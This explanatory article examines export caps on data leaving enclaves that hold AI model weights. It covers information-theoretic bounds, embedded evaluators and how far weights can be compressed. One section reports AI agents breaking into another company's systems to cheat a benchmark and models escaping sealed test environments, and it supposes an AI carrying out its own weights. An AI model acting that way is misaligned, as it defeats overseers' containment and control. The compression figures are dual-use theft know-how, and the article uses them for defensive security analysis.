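# Limits on how much data can leave an environment that holds AI model weights

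## What an export cap is and why model weights suit one

An export cap limits the total amount of data that may leave the computing environment where a developer keeps an AI model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and running the model requires only the weights and a comparatively short piece of code. The weights of the largest models fill hundreds of gigabytes or several terabytes. Most research on a model produces something far smaller, such as a table of test scores, a few charts or a written report. Some security researchers and developers want to use this difference in size as a defense. If the total data that leaves the environment is smaller than the smallest working copy of the model, nobody can have carried the model out, even if an intruder controlled every computer inside.

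### Why weights are worth stealing

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a passage of text and, through many multiplications and additions, computes which token (a word or a fragment of one) is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text until the predictions are good. Everything the finished model can do, from translating a contract to finding a flaw in a bank's software, depends on those weights.

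Producing model weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization that interviewed 32 experts for its report on protecting weights, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, along with the work of collecting data and refining the training method. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which RAND notes a thief might infer from the weights. Both models are now old and prices have changed, but stealing weights still avoids the cost of training.

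Theft is also permanent. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it offers its models through an online service partly because it can tighten access when it discovers harmful uses, which a developer cannot do once others have the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers misusing a model through that service. A stolen copy runs on the thief's own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites are about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

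The thief could also be an AI system. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. The OpenAI agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark, not to copy weights, but a system that can get out of a sealed environment might one day take its own weights with it.

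### Who wants to work beside the weights

A developer could keep everyone but a few engineers away from the weights, but two groups have good reasons to want access. One is interpretability researchers, who study how a model works internally by examining its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A public chatbot returns only the finished text, so these researchers need access to a running copy of the weights.

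Outside evaluators test whether a model is dangerous and whether it behaves as its developer intends. They bring specialist knowledge and think of tests that a company's own staff have not, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). To trace how a model came to misbehave, they may need its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training records and the code. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, argued in October 2026 that independent experimenters should ideally have the same code and infrastructure access as an employee who studies similar questions (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

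Developers could instead send the weights to the evaluators, but every extra copy gives thieves another target, and evaluators already attract attackers. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Bringing the researchers to the weights avoids the extra copies but lets more people into the environment where a theft would begin.

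In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the move, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, dates Altman's own pledge of "employee-like access" to September 12. At the end of the month six companies, among them Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

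Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, in October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have narrower access, and Anthropic is developing three tiers that differ in what evaluators may see and whether they need approval to publish.

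OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups and provides for a secure, on-site environment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company assessing whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will send researchers to analyze models' internals during training. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation.

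Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat and that their access is narrow. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

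Developers are reluctant to give outside evaluators access partly because they fear what the evaluators might take with them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The resulting agreements deal mostly with the content of reports, such as who may redact what and whether the evaluator may object in public. An export cap instead limits how much data can leave the environment. If a developer could be confident that no one inside could take its weights, it would have one less reason to refuse access.

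### The terms, and what a cap is not

A weight enclave is the closed computing environment, with controlled exits, in which a developer holds and uses the weights. Researchers inside can run the model, record its activations and retrain it, but only on the enclave's machines. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can provide interfaces that let people work with the weights but make copying them hard. An export, or egress, is any data that leaves the enclave, whether by network, on a storage medium or with a person. Examples include a chart sent by email and the data on a memory card hidden in a shoe.

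A rate limit restricts how many bits can be exported per second or per day, while an export cap restricts the total over a stated period or over the model's life. Even a slow leak can export a lot of data if it runs for long enough. At one megabyte per second, which is slower than most home internet connections, a line carries 86 gigabytes in a day and more than 31 terabytes in a year. A rate limit therefore gives people time to notice a theft, but only a cap limits how much can eventually be taken. An information budget is an export cap that the developer divides among people, projects or purposes, with a running record of what each has used. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes, twenty projects might get 500 megabytes each.

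Content filtering resembles an export cap, but it inspects what a file contains and blocks forbidden material. This requires recognizing the material, which a capable thief will disguise. A cap counts the bits in a file, regardless of what they appear to mean.

Encryption makes a copy of the weights useless without the key. It protects them in storage and in transit, but the processor needs the unencrypted values to compute, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them or the key. An export cap is designed for that situation and restricts how much data can leave the environment even after an intruder has read the weights.

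Query limits on a public service restrict how many questions a customer may ask. They curb misuse and make it harder to train an imitation of the model on its answers. But they apply only to customers using the public service, not to an engineer with a maintenance connection. If an enclave also serves the public, its answers to customers count as exports too.

### A reference model

For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 2 terabytes when each parameter is stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), a common uncompressed format. Compression methods reduce the number of bits per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. The table shows four sizes, how long each would take to leave through a line limited to one megabyte per second, and the safety margin after 10 gigabytes of exports.

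| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Time to export at 1 MB per second | Safety margin after 10 GB of exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 23 days | 200 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 50 |
| 1 | 125 GB | 35 hours | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours | 1.25 |

The safety margin is the smallest useful payload divided by the total data exported so far. The smallest useful payload is the fewest bits from which a recipient could rebuild a model with the capabilities that matter. Each row of the table shows the margin if the payload is the size in that row. Once the margin falls below 1, the cap alone no longer rules out theft. The lower rows show how much the margin depends on compression, though a model of this kind may no longer work at a tenth of a bit per parameter.

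### Where the idea came from

Security engineers have long watched for unusually large outbound transfers, and nobody claims to have invented applying this practice to AI. RAND's report, which followed an interim version in 2023, lists the size of frontier models among its technical assumptions and says that this size makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. The main obstacle, according to the report, is that commercial models have to be available online around the clock, so a developer cannot simply disconnect them.

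Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea in detail in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published in February 2024 by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. He considered the hard commercial case, a data center that answers customers' queries all day. He asked whether a developer could cap the center's total uploads so tightly that even an attacker with full control of the servers could not get the weights out. He thought this was possible because he estimated that the answers a developer's best model produces over its lifetime would, before any compression, total at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model itself.

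Greenblatt's design has three zones. The inner zone is a data center that holds the weights. Approved researchers work in an intermediate zone next to it, where they can use the model heavily over a local network. The outer zone handles communication with customers and the rest of the world. The design limits traffic from the inner zone to the other two, and from the intermediate zone to everything outside it. The intermediate zone is close to what embedded evaluators would need. Their case is easier than the one Greenblatt set out to solve, because a few dozen researchers don't have to send answers to millions of customers. He notes that in many types of research, the data never has to leave the local network.

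Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that the proposal could, at relatively low cost, force thieves to defeat the data center's physical security to get the weights, for example by walking out with a thumb drive. He gave about a 60% chance that serious effort on compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees. One reason to expect some benefit is that a thief could probably use only a fraction of the permitted traffic (the usable share) to carry weights, since the rest has to look like normal work. These odds are his own judgment, and he says that he is not a security expert, that he spent about four hours on the post after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and that no specialist had reviewed it. The odds also apply to a commercial service in early 2024, so they do not carry over directly to a research enclave. Since then,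 Anthropic has adopted limits on outbound traffic from the systems that hold its weights, and the proposed SL5 security standard covers similar controls.

### The argument in six premises

The argument for an export cap is that no recipient has the model if the total exported from the enclave is smaller than the smallest useful payload. A developer could rely on such a cap for security only if six premises hold.

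1. Exported bits bound what a thief can steal. Someone who receives 10 gigabytes from the enclave has gained at most 10 gigabytes of information from it, however cleverly an accomplice inside prepared the file.

2. A useful model needs many bits. Compression can shrink the weights, but at some point the capabilities that made them worth stealing disappear, and for a large model that point lies well above the size of ordinary research files.

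3. Legitimate work needs few bits. A report of 10,000 words takes up about 60 kilobytes as plain text, and the reference model at 16 bits per parameter is as large as 33 million such reports. Researchers may produce far more data than this, but most of it can stay inside.

4. The developer can sum exports over people and time. Twenty visitors who each take out one gigabyte have together taken out twenty, and a thief who collects from all of them, or from one of them over several years, gets the total. A cap on each file or each day does not give the guarantee unless somebody keeps the running sum.

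5. The count covers every exit. That means maintenance connections as well as the main network line, discarded hardware, and the pockets of people going home. Greenblatt adds indirect signals, such as the timing of messages, which can carry information without adding to the number of bits sent.

6. The weights are the secret that matters. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because other secrets are so much harder to hold: a model's architecture is small enough to leave in the mind of an engineer, and many more people need to know it. A cap measured in gigabytes is worth having only if the large secret is the one whose loss would do the most harm.

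The case for an export cap rests on different kinds of premises. The claim that a thief can get no more bits than are exported is mathematical. How large a useful model is and how much data researchers need to export are empirical questions, and a new compression method or style of research could change the answers within a year. Adding up exports and monitoring every exit are engineering and staffing problems, which a developer can solve well or badly. Ranking weights above other secrets is a value judgment, and a developer worried about terrorists may rank them differently from one worried about a rival laboratory.

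## What a limit on bits guarantees

The first premise, that the number of bits exported limits how much information a thief can steal, has a short proof. To tell whether the thief could end up with a working model, a developer also needs to know how few bits a working model requires, which is much harder to establish.

### Counting the possible messages

Suppose an enclave holds a secret number 40 bits long. All 2^40 possible values (about 1.1 trillion) are equally likely, so an outsider who guesses once has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right. Now suppose an accomplice inside, who knows the secret, can send out 30 bits. The outsider can then receive at most 2^30 different messages (about 1.07 billion). The two can agree on any code beforehand, but each message can lead to only one guess, so the outsider can guess correctly for at most 2^30 of the 2^40 possible secrets. Whatever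 code they use, the chance of success is therefore at most 1 in 1,024. They can reach that limit if the accomplice sends the first 30 bits and the outsider guesses the last 10.

The same argument works for any secret. Let p be the chance that the recipient's best guess is right before anything leaves. After B bits have left, there are 2^B possible messages, each leads to one guess, and each guess is right with a probability of at most p. The chance of success is therefore at most 2^B × p. This bound holds however the accomplice chooses the message, so it covers compression, encryption, disguise and methods not yet invented. If the accomplice can also send fewer than B bits, the number of possible messages roughly doubles, which loosens the bound by one bit.

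Cryptographers often state this in terms of min-entropy, which measures in bits how hard a secret is to guess. Each additional bit halves the chance that the best guess is right. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues prove in *Fuzzy Extractors* (2008) that a message with 2^B possible values lowers the average min-entropy of a secret by at most B bits. In the example, a 30-bit message leaves at least 10 of the secret's 40 bits, so the best guess is right on average at most once in 2^10, or 1,024, tries.

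### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions needed to identify a value. Twenty questions can identify one object among a million, so an object drawn at random from a million has about 20 bits of entropy. If some objects are much more likely than others, the entropy is lower.

The mutual information between a secret and a message is the average amount by which reading the message reduces the entropy of the secret. It cannot exceed the entropy of the message itself, and a message of B bits has at most B bits of entropy. Writing W for the weights and Y for everything exported:

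I(W; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ B

Here I is mutual information and H is entropy. Later processing cannot raise I, because a computer that receives only Y cannot add information about W that was not already in Y.

Mutual information is an average, so a leak with less of it can still be worse. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example that can be applied to an 80-bit secret. One leak reveals the whole secret one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, while another always reveals the first 11 bits. The first has slightly less mutual information (10.2 bits against 11), but it lets an attacker guess the whole secret at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 2^69 for the second. A developer who limited only the average information per export could therefore approve the worse leak. A hard cap on bits avoids this mistake because the full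 file that might leave counts toward the cap.

Issa and colleagues propose a stricter measure called maximal leakage. It is the largest factor by which a message can raise the chance of correctly guessing anything about the secret. A leak of L bits multiplies that chance by at most 2^L, and L cannot exceed the number of bits in the message. Issa and colleagues prove that the limit still holds if the attacker only needs to come close, gets several tries (compared with the same number of tries and no message), chooses what to guess after reading the message, or values some guesses more than others. Computer scientists had already proved a related result that holds however the attacker values different guesses. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) calls it the "miracle" theorem.

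A thief does not need an exact copy of the weights, only a model that works, and the counting argument can be adapted to this case. Suppose a recipient has a procedure for turning B exported bits into a model, using particular computers and data. Let q be the chance that the same procedure would produce a working model from B random bits. Receiving the real message can raise the chance of success to at most 2^B × q, so success can be certain only if B is at least log2(1/q). This gives a lower bound on the size of a useful payload, but nobody can calculate q for a real model, and q depends heavily on what the recipient already has.

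### What the recipient already has

Suppose the outsider in the 40-bit example had already learned 10 bits of the secret from another source. The 30 exported bits would then complete it. The bound still holds, because the export supplied 30 bits of information, which was all the outsider still needed. Dodis and colleagues also prove a conditional form of their result, in which a B-bit message removes at most B bits of the remaining uncertainty, whatever the recipient already knows.

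The amount of information a thief needs to steal depends on what the thief already has, and it can be much smaller than the size of the weights on disk. Many developers publish the weights of their models, and much training text is public. If a secret model were a lightly retrained version of a public one, a thief would need only the changes. Someone with the complete training data, the code, the random starting values and enough computing power could in principle repeat the training run and get nearly the same weights without receiving any data from the enclave.

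Cryptographers have a similar defense in which the missing information is known exactly. *Format Preserving Encryption in the Bounded Retrieval Model* (2023) describes a model in which an intruder can leak only part of what a computer stores, for example 10 percent of the hard drive, because a larger transfer would attract attention or the outgoing channel is too narrow. The defender uses a secret key so large that only a fraction of it can leak. *The Blob* (2020) reports that researchers have worked on schemes against this kind of theft for two decades, and that those in the bounded retrieval model keep encryption fast by using only a randomly chosen part of the key for each operation.

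An export cap relies on the same assumption about the intruder. However, a cryptographer can fill the key with random bits, which nobody can compress or guess. If a tenth of such a key leaks, the other nine tenths are as unpredictable as before. Trained weights contain patterns, so a thief may be able to reconstruct some of the weights that never left. The cap therefore needs a separate argument about how far the weights can be compressed.

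### Valuable secrets can be short

The bound limits how many bits a thief receives, but not how useful those bits are. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, for example, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, attempt problems in mathematics, science and programming, then ask the much stronger Claude Opus ten yes/no questions about its solution, each answered with one bit. On the problems that Haiku had failed and Opus could solve, Haiku's revised answers were right 23 to 72 percent of the time on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. A full written answer from Opus would have taken hundreds to more than a thousand times as many bits.

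However, much of the improvement did not come from Opus. When Haiku answered its own ten questions, it recovered 19 percent of the failed problems in a set of school arithmetic exercises, against 23 percent with answers from Opus. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the figures were 6.5 and 7.9 percent. Opus also had the correct solutions when it answered. The experiment shows that a few bits can be useful when both sides share a model, but not that ten bits can carry a skill, since each set of answers helps with only one problem.

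A thief may also want the model's output more than its weights. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research proposal, points out that someone who has hacked the data center could run the model there without supervision, which he considers less bad than losing the weights but still a serious problem. A working software attack might take only a few kilobytes, and no practical cap on total exports would stop it from leaving.

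The bound also applies only if B covers everything the recipient can observe, including the timing of messages. Issa and colleagues cite an attack in which the timing of encrypted keystrokes cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250.

### The fewest bits for a given quality

A thief will usually accept a somewhat worse copy if it is much smaller. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1959, describes this trade-off between size and accuracy. The rate is the number of bits sent for each number in the original. The distortion measures how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below D.

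Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Rate Distortion For Model Compression*, apply the theory to neural networks. They begin with a textbook case, in which the numbers come from a bell curve with variance σ² and distortion is the average squared error:

R(D) = ½ log2(σ² / D), for D up to σ²

One bit per number reduces the squared error to a quarter of the variance, two bits reduce it to a sixteenth, and each further bit divides it by four again. If the recipient can tolerate a squared error as large as the variance, the sender need not send anything, because the recipient can use the average for every number. Trained weights are not independent draws, but if the reference model's weights were independent draws from a bell curve, no method could reduce the squared error to a quarter of the variance with less than 125 gigabytes.

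Squared error is also the wrong measure of quality for a stolen model. Very different weights can produce the same outputs. Greenblatt notes that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, computes the same outputs if someone consistently reorders its neurons. A small error in an influential weight can also do more damage than large errors in many unimportant ones. Gao and colleagues therefore define distortion as the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed models, averaged over inputs. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) also measures distortion by the change in outputs.

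For theft, even this is only a substitute for measuring capability, meaning whether the copy can still do the work the thief wants it for. An average over ordinary text may barely change when a model loses a rare skill, such as finding flaws in software, and that skill may be the reason for stealing it. A copy that words every answer differently may still have the skill. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a Meta model with 70 billion parameters might compress to 0.1 bits per parameter, but they base this on how close the numbers stay and did not run full capability tests.

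Nobody can calculate the minimum for a real model. One reason is that the theory averages over a probability distribution of possible models, while a developer has one particular model to protect. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, as does *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding* (2025). Gao and colleagues prove an exact limit for linear models, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, but even there they describe the compression scheme that reaches the limit as intractable in practice. A language model is also far more complicated than a linear model, and there is no formula for its capabilities.

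Another obstacle is that no algorithm can find, for every possible file, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The problem is no easier if any file that passes a capability test will do. To rule out every payload below a certain size, someone would have to show that no short program ever outputs a passing model, and there is no general method for telling whether a running program will eventually produce something.

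Every published compression result is an upper limit on the smallest useful payload, and experiments can only lower that limit. A researcher who rebuilds a working model from 100 gigabytes shows that the minimum is at most 100 gigabytes. If the same researcher fails with 50, the minimum could still be 50 or less, because a different method might succeed.

### The safety margin on hard cases

Written out with the conditions it depends on, the safety margin is:

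M = S(c, k, r) / E

S is the smallest useful payload and E is the total exported, both in bits. S depends on the capability the thief wants (c), what the thief already has (k) and the resources the thief can use for rebuilding (r). Since nobody knows S, a developer has to substitute the best published compression result, so the margin it calculates is an upper limit on the true one. The developer could also multiply the margin by ten if it believed that a thief could use only a tenth of the exports. But that belief depends on how well reviewers can spot hidden data, which the mathematics does not cover.

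Some thieves need far less than a full copy of the original. One might accept a damaged model, because lowering c lowers S. But a copy that performs no better than the best free model is not worth stealing, so the payload has to preserve at least part of the original's lead over free models. That lead may be small for a developer that is only months ahead, and large for one with an unusually dangerous capability.

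A thief who can spend heavily on retraining is harder to stop. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.58 bits per parameter, then repaired it by training on 1 billion tokens, about one seven-thousandth of what the original had seen. The repaired copy scored 48 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, against 57 percent for the original. Random weights given the same training scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge must have come mostly from the compressed weights. If the same compression rate worked for the reference model, the payload would be 72.5 gigabytes and the margin after 10 gigabytes of exports would be 7.25, down from 50 for a copy at 4 bits per parameter. That rate might not work for the reference model, which is more than 600 times larger than the tested model.

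Retraining does not break the information bound, because the extra information comes from the training text, which the thief already had. As r grows, S keeps falling, and it reaches zero for a thief who can afford to train an equally good model from scratch. An export cap does not hinder such a thief, but stealing the model would also save them very little. The cap is useful against anyone who lacks the money, chips, data or know-how to train such a model.

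The formula gives the least assurance against a thief who wants a single skill, because the thief could start from a good public model and would need only the changes that add that skill. Researchers already adapt models to new subjects with sets of changes that are small compared with the full weights. It is unclear how small a set could carry, for example, a frontier model's ability to attack computer networks, and results for whole models do not show this. A margin calculated for the complete model is therefore not a reliable guide for a developer that mainly fears the theft of one skill.

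### Whether an unknown minimum can support a guarantee

A skeptic could object that this is not a guarantee, because the developer can prove that a thief has received at most 10 gigabytes but not that 10 gigabytes are too few to reconstruct the model. The second claim assumes that models can't be compressed further simply because researchers haven't yet managed it, and they may do better next year. Worse, the developer cannot take back data that has left, so if someone who kept every export finds a better method of reconstruction in two years, the old files could become sufficient.

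A wide margin leaves room for error in estimates of how far weights can be compressed. If the developer exports 100 megabytes in total, the reference model is 5,000 times as large as the exports at 4 bits per parameter, and still 125 times as large at 0.1 bits, which is untested. Researchers would have to improve on 0.1 bits more than a hundredfold before the exports could contain a working model. Most encryption also relies on unproven assumptions. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, so engineers choose keys long enough to withstand considerable progress in factoring.

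The comparison with encryption slightly overstates the assurance that the cap provides. Mathematicians have been trying to factor large numbers for centuries, while Brown and colleagues report that researchers who worked on compressing language models had not previously considered theft. Those researchers wanted copies that run efficiently, but a thief does not need efficiency. The first serious attempts at a neglected problem often bring large improvements, so a developer should expect the estimate of S to fall further.

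The skeptic is right that the cap cannot prove safety, but the reply still holds where exports are small, because a developer with a margin in the hundreds does not need a precise value of S. A developer with a margin of 5 or 10 does need one and cannot get it. To leave room for a tenfold improvement in compression beyond 0.1 bits per parameter, a developer would have to stop exports from the reference model at 1.25 gigabytes. The margin for a given thief can also only shrink, since E never falls and each new compression result lowers the estimate of S. But models become outdated, and there is little reason to steal one once free models match its capabilities.

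## How small a model can be made and still work

Nobody can calculate the smallest useful payload, so a developer has to estimate it from experiments in which researchers shrink a model and test it. Most of the savings come from storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization), deleting weights (pruning), and replacing a large table of weights with two smaller ones (low-rank factorization). For a model with a trillion parameters, tests support an estimate of around 270 gigabytes. Lower estimates come from models hundreds of times smaller, or from measurements that do not test what the compressed copy can do.

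### Quantization

A weight stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 different values. Quantization allows only a few values and records which of them to use for each weight. Suppose four weights are 0.62, −0.35, 0.08 and −0.91. With 2 bits per weight, the format can distinguish four values, such as −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Rounding each weight to the nearest of these gives 0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and −0.9, which can be stored in 8 bits instead of 64. Some of the errors are large (0.08 became 0.3), but each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, so many errors cancel out.

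The file also has to include the scale, which is 0.3 in this example. Weights vary in size across a model, so most formats store a separate scale for each small group of weights. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a model described as 4-bit may need 4.5 bits per weight.

*GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that early methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, which round each weight separately, lose quality when they use fewer than 3 to 4 bits per weight. Later methods such as AQLM and QTIP reach 2 to 3 bits by rounding groups of weights together. For example, a method might replace each group of eight weights with the closest entry in a shared list of 256 typical groups, so that each group takes 8 bits to store, or 1 bit per weight. These methods are hard to apply to very large models. The paper's own method, also called GSQ, rounds weights separately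 but learns which value each weight should take by checking how well the result reproduces the original outputs. On Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, at 2 bits per weight, GSQ scored more than 4 points above the best earlier method that rounds weights separately and less than 2 points below QTIP.

Quality can fall abruptly between 3 and 2 bits per weight. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports scores for Mixtral 8x7B, an older model from Mistral, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The model scored 67.9 percent at 16 bits, 64.8 percent at 3 bits and only 42.8 percent at 2 bits. Guessing would score 25 percent. Giving more bits to the more sensitive parts of the model, while keeping the average at 2 bits, raised the score to 50.3 percent.

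Some developers now release their models at about 4 bits per weight from the start. In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to its model card, the later stages of training used 4-bit weights, so the model learned to work with the rounding errors. According to Moonshot's announcement, K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models tested. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from another Chinese developer, describes similar 4-bit training for the part of the model that takes up most of the memory.

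A 4-bit file can therefore be the full product rather than a degraded copy. A developer with a model like the reference model should start from 500 gigabytes, even if it keeps its own copy at 16 bits. Researchers usually measure compression from 16 bits, so a method that shrinks a model "16 times" makes a 4-bit model only four times smaller.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least. For example, keeping the four largest of the eight weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05, −0.7, 0.2, −0.03 and 0.6, ignoring signs, leaves 0.9, 0.4, −0.7 and 0.6. The file must also record their original positions. There are 70 ways to choose four positions out of eight, so this record takes about 6.13 bits, or roughly 0.77 bits per original weight. If weights are stored at 16 bits each, deleting half of them saves 8 bits per original weight, and the record hardly matters. At 4 bits each, the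 saving is only 2 bits, and the record uses more than a third of it. SparseGPT, a method from 2023, improved on simple deletion by adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones.

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. These models can be pruned more coarsely by deleting whole experts, which requires almost no record of which weights were removed.

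*Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) compares several methods on Kimi-K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters, like the reference model. Its released 4-bit version is about 595 gigabytes. The table shows how much of the original average score each version kept on six tests of general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics.

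| Version of Kimi-K2.5 | Bits per expert weight | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 4.50 | 100% |
| Half the weights in each expert deleted, the rest at 4 bits | 2.75 | 96.1% |
| Half the experts deleted, the rest at 4 bits | 2.25 | 98.0% |
| GSQ at 2 bits, nothing deleted | 2.13 | 94.2% |

A trillion-parameter model already stored at 4 bits per parameter can therefore be shrunk by half and still do well on general tests. At 2.13 bits per parameter, the reference model would take up 266 gigabytes.

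Compression lowers scores more on harder tests. Lee and colleagues also tested their own 2.75-bit version on three reasoning benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it scored 96.3 percent, almost the same as the original. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong high school students, the score fell from 95.7 to 84.7 percent, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 89.5 to 76.5 percent. A version made with an older method called JSQ kept 82 percent of the original's general score but only 17 percent of its reasoning score, and 88 percent of that version's attempts on AIME hit the length limit before finishing. The main reasoning comparison leaves out the version with half the experts and the 2-bit version, so they may have similar losses despite their strong general scores.

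This matters for an export cap because a thief would want a leading model for its hardest skills. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, and the two closed models it trails score within two points of each other on GPQA. If a stolen copy of either closed model lost 13 points, it would score lower on that test than Kimi K3.

### Low-rank factorization

The weights of a layer form a table of numbers, or matrix. Some matrices can be reproduced from far fewer numbers than they contain. For example, the rows (2, 4, 6), (3, 6, 9) and (5, 10, 15) are all multiples of (1, 2, 3). Storing that row and the multipliers 2, 3 and 5 takes six numbers instead of nine. This matrix has rank 1, because one row and one column of multipliers are enough to reproduce it. A matrix of rank r needs r such pairs.

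If a matrix has m rows and n columns, a version of rank r takes r(m + n) numbers instead of m × n. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million numbers, and a version of rank 512 has 4.2 million, a quarter as many. A version of rank 2,048 has as many numbers as the original.

Real weights are much less regular than the example. Singular value decomposition finds the closest matrix of a given rank, but that matrix may still be a poor match. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, found that the plus and minus signs of trained weights look almost exactly like coin flips and resist low-rank approximation. So a method that keeps every sign needs about 1 bit per weight before it stores anything about the weights' sizes. Sakai and Ichikawa call this the one-bit wall.

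Methods that go below 1 bit per weight have to encode many weights together. *ShamAN-Q* (2026) builds on one called NanoQuant, which combines factorization with 1-bit quantization. Each number in the two smaller matrices takes one bit, so an m-by-n layer factored at rank r needs r(m + n) bits. In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, a rank of 1,024 comes to half a bit per original weight. *ShamAN-Q* describes 4-bit quantization as well established and 2-bit quantization as maturing, but notes that compression below 1 bit changes nearly every weight.

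Several groups nevertheless claim good results there. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that its models at 0.9 bits outperform 2-bit methods, in tests on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports "tolerable" losses at rates down to 0.5 bits. The original LLaMA models date from 2023, and developers now train on far more text. Earlier research cited in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations* (Panferov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) found that quantizing a finished model does more damage the more data it was trained on. Results on older models may therefore make newer ones look easier to compress than they are.

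The one-bit wall does not set a minimum size for a stolen model either, since very different weights can produce the same outputs. Sakai and Ichikawa could avoid the wall by training a network from scratch with patterned signs. They also found that most weights keep the sign they had at random initialization. Someone who knew the starting values might therefore already know most of the signs, which suggests that a developer should protect those values as carefully as the weights.

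### Whether the savings multiply

The reductions in file size multiply, apart from the overhead. Deleting half the weights and storing the rest in a quarter of the bits gives a file one eighth as large, plus the record of positions and the scales. In the Kimi-K2.5 experiment, keeping half the weights at 4 bits each would take 2 bits per original weight, but the overhead raised this to 2.75.

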